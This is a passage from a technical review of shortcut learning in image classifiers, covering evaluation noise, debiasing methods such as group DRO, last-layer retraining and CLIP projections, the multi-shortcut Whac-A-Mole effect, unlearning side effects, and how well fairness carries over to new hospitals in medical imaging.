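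The ratio misleads when the original gain is close to zero. A gain of 0.5 points that becomes 2 points gives a retained gain of 4, which looks large but may be noise. The sign can also mislead, because the ratio is positive when the correction does harm both before and after the shift. It can also be negative for a correction that works as intended. The earlier example lost 3.25 points on data like the training set and gained 12.5 on balanced data, which gives −3.8.

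Nor does the ratio reflect how good the model is. If a shift lowers both models' worst-group accuracy by 30 points, from 50% and 80% to 20% and 50%, the retained gain is a perfect 1, but the corrected model is now wrong on half of that group. The four raw scores therefore need to appear beside it. (The SAEBench score is also a ratio, but it compares a gain with the largest possible gain on one balanced test, so it doesn't measure retention.)

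### How many minority examples are enough?

If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ examples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 80% measured on 25 minority examples has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the range within two standard errors is 64% to 96%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 1,600 examples.

Measured worst-group accuracy also tends to be too low, because it is the lowest of several noisy numbers. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on every group, and a test set has 25 examples from each of four groups. The lowest of the four measured accuracies will average about 72%, even though the model is equally accurate on every group.

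Comparing two models on the same images removes only some of the noise. If a correction fixes 6 of the 25 images and breaks 1, the gain is 20 points with a standard error of about 10. If the gain is again 20 points on 25 images from the new distribution, the retained gain is 1, with a standard error of roughly 0.7. Such a test can hardly distinguish a correction that keeps its effect on the new distribution from one that loses most of it.

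### Corrections with eight minority examples

Delzer and Bender tested what happens when minority examples are scarce throughout development, as they often are in medicine. They used five sources of images:

| Source | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Is the small square dark or bright? | Background brightness |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
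| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Sex |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast of two hospitals' images |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle growing? | Its size |

There are two datasets of 1,000 images for every source except Follicles. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class has its usual value of the shortcut, which leaves two minority groups, each with 1% of the images. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the shortcut's values and the other is skewed, which leaves one minority group. In both versions, each minority group has 8 training images and 2 validation images. Follicles keeps its natural correlation and has 1,507 images.

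They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset from random weights. On symmetric Squares it reached 97.5% on the validation set but 51.1% on a balanced test set, with 1.8% on the worst group. They then applied five corrections to the same trained models:

- Last-layer retraining used a balanced subset of the training data, which meant 8 images per group except on Follicles.
- Group DRO, normally a way to train from scratch, continued training the whole biased network.
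- P-ClArC projected out the shortcut direction, followed by a short fine-tuning of the later layers.
- RR-ClArC fine-tuned the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) used a generative model to alter each image until the classifier changed its answer. A teacher then judged whether the correct label had really changed. If it hadn't, the altered image joined the training set with its old label, and the last layer was trained again.

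With true group labels, the results were as follows. Each cell gives the mean of the four group accuracies, then the worst group's accuracy, in per cent:

| Dataset | Original | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
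| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
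| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Averaged over the nine datasets, mean group accuracy rose by 4.2 points with last-layer retraining, 6.6 with group DRO, 10.6 with P-ClArC, 14.3 with RR-ClArC and 19.4 with CFKD. Some of the smaller differences on individual datasets mean little. The minority group in the Blond test sets has 165 people, so P-ClArC's improvement on the symmetric version, from 38.2% to 38.8%, is one more photograph classified correctly.

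Last-layer retraining did far worse here than on the standard benchmarks, where it rivals group DRO. The original network had usually memorised the 32 images used for refitting, so the loss was already near zero and the weights barely changed. Its inventors recommend held-out data for this reason, but Delzer and Bender wanted every method to start from the same model and the same data. The method gained 10 points on Follicles, where there were 93 images per group and the original model classified only 81.6% of them correctly.

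CFKD also changed only the last layer, so its lead comes from better data. But unlike the other methods, it used a teacher model trained on data without the correlation. The teacher stood in for a human expert, who would have had to judge about 4,000 altered images per dataset. CFKD brought no improvement on asymmetric Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender couldn't tell why from the altered images.

All of these gains were measured under subpopulation shift. Both hospitals in the Camelyon17 test set also supplied training images, so the study doesn't measure how well any correction would work at a third hospital.

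### Inferred group labels

Four of the five methods need to know which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels inferred by spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes how much each part of an image or layer contributed to the prediction and clusters images with similar patterns. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they drew most of the clusters by hand. Even then, they got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and for neither version of CelebA Blond. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the 30 images assigned to one minority group belonged to it.

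On those five datasets, the average gains in mean group accuracy were:

| Method | True labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 5.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Group DRO | 7.3 points | 6.5 points |
| P-ClArC | 13.9 points | 10.7 points |
| RR-ClArC | 15.4 points | 12.1 points |
| CFKD (needs no group labels) | 21.3 points | – |

Label errors don't explain every difference. On symmetric Squares the inferred labels were almost perfect, but RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with them and 79.6% with the true ones.

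### Why validation picked the wrong models

Much of that instability came from choosing the settings. CFKD used the teacher's judgements to choose them, while the other methods used mean group accuracy on the validation set. When a minority group has only two validation images, misclassifying one lowers that group's accuracy by 50 points and the mean by 12.5.

A long search can easily select a model that did well on the validation set by luck. A model that is right on half of all minority images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four minority images in a symmetric validation set right. P-ClArC's search covered 13 positions in the network, two classes and two ways to estimate the direction, which gives at least 52 combinations. If these were 52 independent models of that quality, the chance that at least one would get all four right would be about 97%. Settings for the same network aren't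 independent, so the true chance is lower, but it still rises with the number of settings tried.

In Delzer and Bender's experiments, the validation set did not always select the model that did best on the test set. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, the validation set favoured an edit after layer 1, while layer 6 did best on the test set. On Follicles, the selected P-ClArC model scored 76.6%, but would have scored 81.1% with a pattern-based vector and the same settings otherwise. With inferred labels on symmetric Smiling, the selected RR-ClArC model scored 57.0%, although another of the top 20 candidates did about as well as the best model fitted with true labels. The estimated direction was good enough, but wrong labels in the validation set led to the wrong choice. Group DRO and last-layer retraining have few settings to tune, so their selection depended less on luck.

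### Do benchmarks agree on the best method?

Published benchmarks can rank methods differently, which is a problem for anyone who relies on them because they have too little data to compare methods themselves. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared benchmarks using the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published in *Change is Hard*. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA correlated only mildly, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, another image benchmark, correlated negatively. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. The methods' scores were about equally spread out on these two benchmarks, so they don't disagree because one is too easy to separate the methods.

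Bell and colleagues suggest that benchmarks differ in how much of their difficulty comes from the shortcut. To measure this, they train one model in the standard way and another with rare groups weighted up, and compare the probabilities that the two give to the correct labels $Y$ of the worst group's test inputs $X$:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{standard}})}$$

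A high $K$ means that discouraging the shortcut helps the worst group a lot. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, where reweighting hurts the worst group. A method that suppresses shortcuts well therefore has little to fix on NICO++. Most of the benchmarks agreed more strongly with benchmarks that had a similar $K$.

They also found that ImageNetBG barely has a worst group, since the standard deviation of its group accuracies is only 0.65 points. The gains on ImageNetBG in *Change is Hard* may be tiny because there was nothing to correct, so they aren't good evidence that corrections fail on unseen attributes.

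Bell and colleagues recommend computing $K$ for one's own data and using the best method from the benchmark with the closest value. When they tested this on eight datasets, it gave the best or joint-best result on five. But on average it beat always using group DRO, the best method across all benchmarks, by only about a third of a point. Computing $K$ also requires group labels.

### Which groups?

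The choice of groups can determine whether a correction seems to work. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied data in which the groups with unequal accuracy are not the cause of the problem. In their chest X-ray experiment, models had to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut was a pacemaker. The presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. A standard model's accuracy on validation data from the same distribution differed by 11.6 points between the sexes.

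The obvious response is to balance the sexes. But they were already equally common and equally often ill, so balancing them still leaves 87.5% of the images bias-aligned. Balancing the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis brings this down to 50%. Alloula and colleagues ran the same design on digits, portraits and online comments. The table gives the average results for group DRO and resampling, with accuracy measured on the two halves of the population that play the role of the sexes:

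| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse half | Gap between the halves |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| The two halves | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Shortcut, label and half | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The differences among the first three rows are within the noise. But using the two halves as groups lowered overall performance in 10 of the 16 experiments, which included two further training methods. Labelling errors mattered less than the choice of attribute, since accuracy on the worse half was still 74.1% with half of the shortcut-and-label groups mislabelled. These methods retrain the network, but balancing data for a new last layer also requires choosing an attribute.

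The choice of evaluation groups can also hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. In the comments data, the shortcut was any mention of gender and the label was toxicity. When the correlation between them disappeared, a standard model's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 72.6%. But its accuracy on comments with and without a mention of gender differed by only 0.4 points, because both sets contained the same number of bias-conflicting comments. The reliance is visible only in groups defined by both shortcut and label.

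### Gaps that a better model would not close

Even with well-chosen groups, a gap in accuracy can arise because outcomes are harder to predict in one group than another, not because the model is defective. Suppose a model gives each patient's true risk of a disease given the inputs. In one demographic, half the patients have a risk of 10% and half 90%, so predicting the more likely outcome is right 90% of the time. In another demographic, the risks are 30% and 70%, so the same rule is right 70% of the time. No model with those inputs could close the 20-point gap without doing worse on the first demographic.

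Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that such gaps are normal when the data differ between groups. They propose a controlled comparison. For a demographic $a$, choose a variable $V$ that might explain the gap, such as the inputs or the true outcome, and weight the whole population so that $V$ is distributed as it is in $a$. Then compare the average score $m$ in that demographic with the weighted average:

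$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[m \mid A=a] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{weighted}}[m]$$

If $T_a$ is close to zero, differences in $V$ can explain the gap. In US census data, differences in the inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance.

This helps interpret a gap that widens after a shift, since the new population may simply include more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. But a value near zero doesn't mean the model is good. If the inputs relate to the outcome in the same way for everyone, even a very poor model that ignores demographics will score near zero when $V$ is the inputs.

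Robustness is harder to measure when some people are missing from the data. If a person's chance of being included depends on both their outcome and their demographic, the best model for the collected data can misjudge one demographic's risk in deployment. Pfohl and colleagues point out that evaluators can't detect this error from any score computed on those data without an assumption about who is missing.

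## What happens when the data contain more than one shortcut?

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) built UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, to study how correcting one affects a model's use of the other.

Each UrbanCars picture shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. In the training set, 95% of urban cars appear on an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% appear next to an urban object, such as a stop sign. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. The two shortcuts, background and object, are independent within each class, so both match the car's class in 90.25% of pictures, only the object matches in 4.75%, only the background matches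 in 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. In the validation and test sets, all combinations are equally common.

Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the pictures where both shortcuts mislead, so Li and colleagues also score the pictures where only one does. (*Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) likewise argues that metrics designed for a single bias miss the way several interact.)

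### Reducing one shortcut can expose the other

Li and colleagues gave some methods labels for only one of the shortcuts, as would happen if nobody had noticed the other. Their results correspond to these accuracies:

| Method | Data like the training set | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.8% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
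| Last-layer retraining, background labels | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Last-layer retraining, both labels | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |

With only background labels, group DRO gained 8.6 points on unusual backgrounds but lost 17.4 on unusual objects. Last-layer retraining produced smaller changes in the same directions. With only object labels, both methods did worse on unusual backgrounds. Li and colleagues compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up.

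This harm occurs under subpopulation shift. On data like the training set, the background corrections lower performance by at most 1.8 points. They help if cars start to appear on unusual backgrounds, but do harm if only the objects change.

Last-layer retraining performs about as well as group DRO on Waterbirds, but here it scored 31 points lower on the hardest pictures, even with labels for both shortcuts. Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, did much better, scoring 90.8% on those pictures. It trains one last layer on the original pictures, one on pictures with swapped backgrounds and one on pictures with swapped objects. Another classifier predicts which kind of change a new picture contains and weights the three layers accordingly. This requires no shortcut labels, but someone must know what kinds of shortcut to expect. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues also trained the rest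 of the network.

### Does the model rely more on the remaining shortcut?

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a different explanation for the lost accuracy. In a simplified linear model, the core feature and each shortcut have a salience $s$, and the classifier is right when

$$s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{disagree}} s_j > 0$$

The sums cover the shortcuts that the correction has left in place, according to whether they agree with the label. Suppose the core feature has salience 2 and each shortcut has salience 3. The totals are then:

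| Picture | No correction | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both usual | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Unusual background | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Unusual object | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Both unusual | −4 | −1 | 2 |

Removing the background makes the classifier wrong on pictures with an unusual object, even though the object's salience is still 3. The classifier used to get these pictures right only because the usual background outweighed the misleading object. So a wider gap on unusual objects doesn't prove that the model now relies more on objects.

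Removing one shortcut raises the lowest total from −4 to −1, and removing both raises it to 2. Alavi proves that in this model, removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, though it can lower accuracy on other groups. If the core feature had salience 4, removing either shortcut would be enough, since 4 − 3 is positive. In simulations, 99.4% of 19,200 changes in group accuracy had the predicted sign, and deep networks showed the same pattern.

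However, the theorem assumes that the correction leaves the core feature intact. Alavi's corrections retrain the classifier on edited pictures, such as pictures with random backgrounds. Deleting directions from a frozen model's embeddings (its final activation vectors) may remove part of the core feature along with the shortcut.

### Finding the directions from text

CLIP places images and text in the same embedding space, so a written description can replace labelled pictures of a shortcut. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, use this in a method called RoboShot. They ask a language model for the spurious differences between waterbirds and landbirds. If it answers "water background" and "land background", CLIP's text encoder $g$ turns the two phrases into a direction:

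$$v = \frac{g(\text{water background}) - g(\text{land background})}{\lVert g(\text{water background}) - g(\text{land background}) \rVert}$$

RoboShot subtracts each image embedding's component along $v$. It also prompts for the true differences, such as beak length, and doubles the embedding's components along the corresponding directions.

The text doesn't have to describe the shortcut perfectly. In Adila and colleagues' example, $w$ stands for water and $b$ for landbird, while $-w$ and $-b$ stand for land and waterbird. A landbird on water has the embedding $0.7w + 0.3b$, and the class embeddings are $0.4w - 0.6b$ for waterbirds and $-0.4w + 0.6b$ for landbirds. The picture scores 0.10 as a waterbird and −0.10 as a landbird, so CLIP misclassifies it. Removing the slightly inaccurate direction $0.9w + 0.1b$ changes the scores to −0.14 and 0.14, which gives the correct class. But both the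 example and the paper's theory assume that different concepts are at right angles.

PRISM, from Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, asks a language model to suggest shortcuts from the class names alone and to write scene descriptions that combine each class with each suggested shortcut. It then learns a linear map that brings descriptions of the same class together when their shortcuts differ, and pushes descriptions of different classes apart when they share a shortcut. The same map then applies to images. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, puts the embeddings of the shortcut phrases in the columns of a matrix $A$ and removes everything they span:

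$$P = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

In *FairerCLIP* (Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti, 2024), by contrast, a person names the shortcut, and the method learns from images as well as text. It fits nonlinear maps that make the embeddings depend strongly on the class and weakly on the shortcut, while keeping images aligned with their descriptions. If the images have no labels, it uses CLIP's own predictions as labels.

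These methods can work well with one shortcut. On Waterbirds, Molahasani and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 36.4% for uncorrected CLIP, 45.2% for RoboShot, 69.5% for PRISM-mini, 78.1% for FairerCLIP and 84.2% for PRISM. But PRISM's accuracy depends on which language model writes its descriptions. On CelebA, it reached 84.0% with GPT-4o and 58.9% with a Llama model, which is below the 72.8% of uncorrected CLIP.

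### The same methods on UrbanCars

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested these methods on frozen CLIP embeddings of UrbanCars. They classified each corrected embedding in two ways: by comparing it with descriptions of the classes, as CLIP normally does, and with a new linear classifier fitted to the biased training set. They also tried SEM$_i$, which edits only the embeddings of the class descriptions and needs nobody to name a shortcut. The table gives accuracy on the worse of the two groups where both shortcuts mislead:

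| Correction | Comparison with text | New linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 38.71% |
| RoboShot | 0.00% | 8.06% |
| PRISM | 1.61% | 3.23% |
| PRISM, true shortcuts named | 30.65% | 17.74% |
| PRISM-mini | 6.45% | 11.29% |
| PRISM-mini, true shortcuts named | 9.68% | 20.97% |
| FairerCLIP | 58.06% | 8.06% |
| SEM$_i$ | 61.29% | 38.71% |

These percentages are consistent with groups of 62 pictures, so the uncorrected linear classifier got 24 of 62 right and the one fitted after PRISM got 2.

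One possible reason is that the language model guessed the wrong shortcuts. Mertia and colleagues tested this by replacing its suggestions with descriptions of the real ones, the background and the object. With a linear classifier, PRISM then got 11 pictures right instead of 2, and PRISM-mini got 13 instead of 7. Poor guesses were part of the problem, but both methods still did worse than no correction.

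FairerCLIP's 58.06% is an important exception. It beats the uncorrected linear classifier by 19 points, with an overall accuracy of 81.25%, so a post-hoc correction can help even when there are two shortcuts. But unlike the text-only methods, FairerCLIP learned from UrbanCars images. Its result also depends on how the embeddings are used. With a new linear classifier, its overall accuracy was 50.81%, about the same as guessing, and Mertia and colleagues don't explain why.

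The text-based methods may fail even when the data contain only one shortcut. On Waterbirds, Mertia and colleagues' uncorrected linear classifier reached 73.67% on the worst group, compared with 70.64% after PRISM-mini, 64.79% after PRISM and 63.60% after RoboShot. However, PRISM beat the uncorrected classifier on two other single-shortcut benchmarks, BAR and BFFHQ.

### Do overlapping shortcuts explain the failure?

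Mertia and colleagues suggest that the two shortcuts overlap in CLIP's embedding space. The cosine between their text directions is 0.58, so removing one direction shortens the other to about 81% of its original length. A newly fitted classifier can compensate by giving the remainder a larger weight. Mertia and colleagues describe this as the Whac-A-Mole effect on frozen embeddings.

The overlap explains why removing one shortcut doesn't remove the other, but not why the correction does worse than no correction. In Alavi's model, cleanly removing one of two shortcuts can't lower worst-group accuracy. Overlap also can't explain PRISM-mini's result when both shortcuts were named, because PRISM-mini's formula removes the whole space spanned by the phrases, whatever the angles between them, and so removes both text directions completely.

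Mertia and colleagues also suggest that the corrections removed information about the cars as well as the shortcuts, and this explanation fits better. A classifier that ignored the car and weighted the two shortcuts equally would be right on every picture where both shortcuts point to the correct class, half of those where they disagree, and none where both point to the wrong class. Its accuracy on the balanced test set would be 50%. The linear classifier fitted after PRISM got 61.49% overall and 3.23% on the worst group, so it seems to have lost more information about the car than about the shortcuts. The images may also contain traces of the shortcuts that the text directions don't capture.

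The class names may have made this worse. The descriptions given to PRISM call the vehicles "urban car" and "country car", although the classes differ in body type. CLIP's embedding of "urban car" is probably strongly associated with city streets, so a correction that removes urban scenes could easily affect the class too.

The failure appears on the benchmark's ordinary balanced test, which is a subpopulation shift from the training data. There was no gain even without a further change, such as a new camera. The failure might not appear on data like the training set, where the classifier that used only the two shortcuts would be right 95% of the time. Mertia and colleagues don't report accuracy on such data.

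### Separating pictures that look too similar

Mertia and colleagues' own method looks for pairs of training images from different classes that have very similar embeddings, without using text. Of all 16 million pairs from different classes, 18.1% share a background type or an object type. Among the 986 pairs above the method's similarity threshold, 94.8% share at least one of these, and 47.6% share both. So when CLIP gives an urban car and a country car very similar embeddings, the reason is usually a shortcut they share.

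The method learns a matrix $W$ that moves such pairs apart. To hold each class together, it also selects same-class pairs with low similarity and brings them closer. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$ after applying $W$, it minimises

$$\underset{\text{different classes}}{\text{mean}}\,[s_{ij} - m_{\text{push}}]_+ \;+\; \underset{\text{same class}}{\text{mean}}\,[m_{\text{pull}} - s_{ij}]_+$$

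where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each pair stops contributing once it passes its margin, $m_{\text{push}}$ or $m_{\text{pull}}$. The method needs class labels but no shortcut labels.

The headline result is 81.18% accuracy for the new method on the worst group, where both shortcuts mislead, compared with 38.71% for the uncorrected classifier. The main results table gives the 81.18% as an average over three runs, with both ways of classifying. The results also give 81.18% as the uncorrected classifier's overall accuracy, but that figure is in doubt. The supplement gives 83.87%, and the stated gap of 45.16 points between the classifier's overall and worst-group accuracy matches only 83.87%. This doesn't affect the worst-group comparison.

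How much the method helps depends on the encoder. With DINOv3, a newer network trained only on images, an uncorrected linear classifier reached 80.65%, and the correction raised this to 83.87%, which is two more pictures classified correctly. Switching from CLIP to DINOv3 therefore helped about as much as correcting CLIP.

The method also needs training pictures that break the correlation. If every urban car had a stop sign and no country car did, no two pictures from different classes would share a stop sign, and the method would have nothing to separate. Mertia and colleagues chose the thresholds and margins separately for each dataset and didn't test a fitted $W$ on pictures from another source.

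### Unlearning one group can change the errors on others

Demographic attributes can overlap in the same way. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to sort CelebA portraits into young women, young men, old women and old men, then tried to make it forget young women. Their simplest method, prompt erasure, sets the embedding of "a photo of a young woman" to zero. CLIP then misclassified every young woman, while its accuracy on old women rose from about 26% to 97%. Its accuracy on men hardly changed.

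Haruna and colleagues call this bias redistribution. CLIP places young women closer to old women than to young men (the average embedding for young women has a cosine of 0.945 with that for old women and 0.885 with that for young men), so "old woman" is the natural second choice for a young woman's picture. The higher accuracy on old women is misleading. The test set has 10,331 young women and 1,916 old women, so if the model now labels all the young women as old, only about 15% of the women it labels old really are.

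Another method did more direct harm to other groups. It subtracts the average embedding of everyone else from that of young women and projects out the resulting direction. After the edit, the smallest CLIP model still recognised 64% of young women, but its accuracy fell by 30 points on young men and 34 on old men. Haruna and colleagues attribute the incomplete forgetting to the high cosine between the two averages, 0.929, and cite LEACE as requiring the averages to be at right angles. LEACE actually requires them to be equal after the edit. Removing their difference makes them equal whatever the angle between them, at least until the method rescales the embeddings.

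The choice of comparison group explains the pattern better. Men make up 80% of "everyone else", so the direction mostly separates women from men. Removing it would make men harder to recognise as men, and accuracy on old women did stay almost the same. This is the mixed-direction problem from the bird example, with sex and age in place of bird and background.

Haruna and colleagues measured all of this damage on the same test pictures that defined the group to forget, so it was present before any distribution shift.

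Unlearning can also weaken a shortcut by accident. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (*Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget*, 2026) tried to make biased image classifiers forget a whole class. A standard unlearning method weakened the shortcut instead, and accuracy on the bias-conflicting examples of that class rose. If a model recognizes waterbirds largely by the water around them, training it to forget waterbirds may mostly reduce its reliance on water.

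### When the correction itself causes the shift

In language models, a similar substitution can stay hidden until further training. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. Reward models tend to give long answers higher scores, so Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalised length while training a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem occurred in the same training without the penalty.

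This failure occurs under distribution shift, unlike the damage to CLIP, and the correction itself causes the shift. A penalty that looks harmless on a fixed set of answers changes which answers the model learns to give. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Telling them apart requires testing the answers the model gives after training and measuring biases besides the one the correction targeted. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to make this distinction.

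## Do fairness gains carry over to new hospitals?

A new hospital usually has different scanners, patients and labelling habits. Several later studies cite the experiment in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the preprint with the Stanford and Boston example.

They trained image networks on 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston. The four tasks were detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or no disease, and the four attributes were age, race, sex, and sex combined with race. The six training algorithms were standard training, resampling, group DRO, weight averaging and two adversarial methods. An adversarial method trains a second network to predict the patient's demographic group from the first network's activations, and trains the first network to make those predictions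 fail. They trained each combination of task, attribute and algorithm with 12 settings and three random seeds, which produced 3,456 models.

For the three diseases, the fairness gap was the difference in false negative rates between two demographic groups. For the "no disease" task, it was the difference in false positive rates, because a false positive on that task means a missed illness. On Boston's own test images, standard models for detecting enlarged hearts had a gap of 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and patients aged 80–100. Group DRO and adversarial training could close this gap while keeping AUROC about the same.

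Yang and colleagues then tested the models on five other datasets, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere, in every combination of task and attribute. Fairness was much less predictable. The correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations, and positive but below 0.5 in 3 more. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race.

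A negative correlation means that models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, so picking the fairest model in Boston would be a bad way to choose one for other hospitals. The correlation pools models from all six algorithms and doesn't compare the same model before and after a correction, so we can't use it to tell whether a correction made the gap worse or to calculate a retained gain. In half of the combinations, fairness in Boston was a reasonable guide to fairness elsewhere.

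### Where a new gap comes from

Let $L(g, D)$ be a model's error rate for demographic group $g$ on dataset $D$, and let $\Delta_g = L(g, D_{\text{new}}) - L(g, D_{\text{old}})$ be how much that rate rises after the move. The decomposition that Yang and colleagues use is then equivalent to

$$\text{gap}_{\text{new}} = \text{gap}_{\text{old}} + \Delta_1 - \Delta_2$$

They apply it to the model that learned to recognise disease-free X-rays at Stanford and then moved to Boston. Its false positive gap between women and men went from −0.1 to 3.2 points. The rate rose by 3.9 points for women and by 0.8 for men, so the model became worse for both sexes, but much more so for women. (The published figures add up to 3.0, not 3.2, which rounding only just explains.)

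The equation holds for any model, so it doesn't explain why the rate rose more for women. About 10% of Stanford's X-rays and 40% of Boston's show no disease, but the false positive rate here counts only ill patients. This difference therefore can't change the rate unless the decision threshold also moves. If the threshold is fixed, the ill women in Boston must have had different diseases from those at Stanford, or their X-rays must have differed in ways that affected the model's predictions.

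A correction that only closes the gap at the hospital where the model was trained removes the first term of the equation and leaves the other two. In this example, the first term was almost zero even without a correction, because the model had hardly any gap at Stanford after standard training.

Two years earlier, Schrouff and colleagues had found a larger change in dermatology. Their network, also uncorrected, was trained on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service to recognise 26 common skin conditions. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 points on new cases from the same service, and by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

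Their statistical tests showed that almost everything had changed. The Colombian patients were older, and some medical conditions were more or less common even among patients of the same age and sex. The images differed too: older women with one type of benign growth had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the US. The data met none of the conditions that would guarantee a stable fairness gap.

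### Choosing a model before the move

A developer usually has to choose a model without any data from the new hospital. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for doing this. They first discarded models whose AUROC in Boston was more than 5% below that of the best standard model, then used each rule to pick one of the remaining models using only Boston data. They measured how much larger the chosen model's fairness gap was on external data than that of the fairest model available, and averaged the difference over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute.

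Picking the model whose activations contained the least information about the patient's demographic led to smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals than picking the model with the smallest gap in Boston. This information was measured by the accuracy of a simple classifier trained to predict the demographic from the activations. When the fairest model was picked from each algorithm, adversarial training gave the smallest average gap at the other hospitals.

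The reported p-values, such as $10^{-93}$ for the comparison between the two rules, make this look more certain than it is. A rank test on 42 results can't produce a value nearly that small. The test seems to have compared 1,000 bootstrap averages for each rule, and more resampling would have made the p-value smaller without adding any hospitals. The 42 results also come from only five external datasets. The rule is a sensible default, but it needs testing on other data.

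*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) provides a case where the two kinds of rule would give different results. Feature disentanglement trains a network to store information about the disease and information about the shortcut in separate parts of its final activations. Training penalizes statistical dependence between the two parts, measured either by distance correlation, which is zero only if the parts are independent, or by an estimate of their mutual information.

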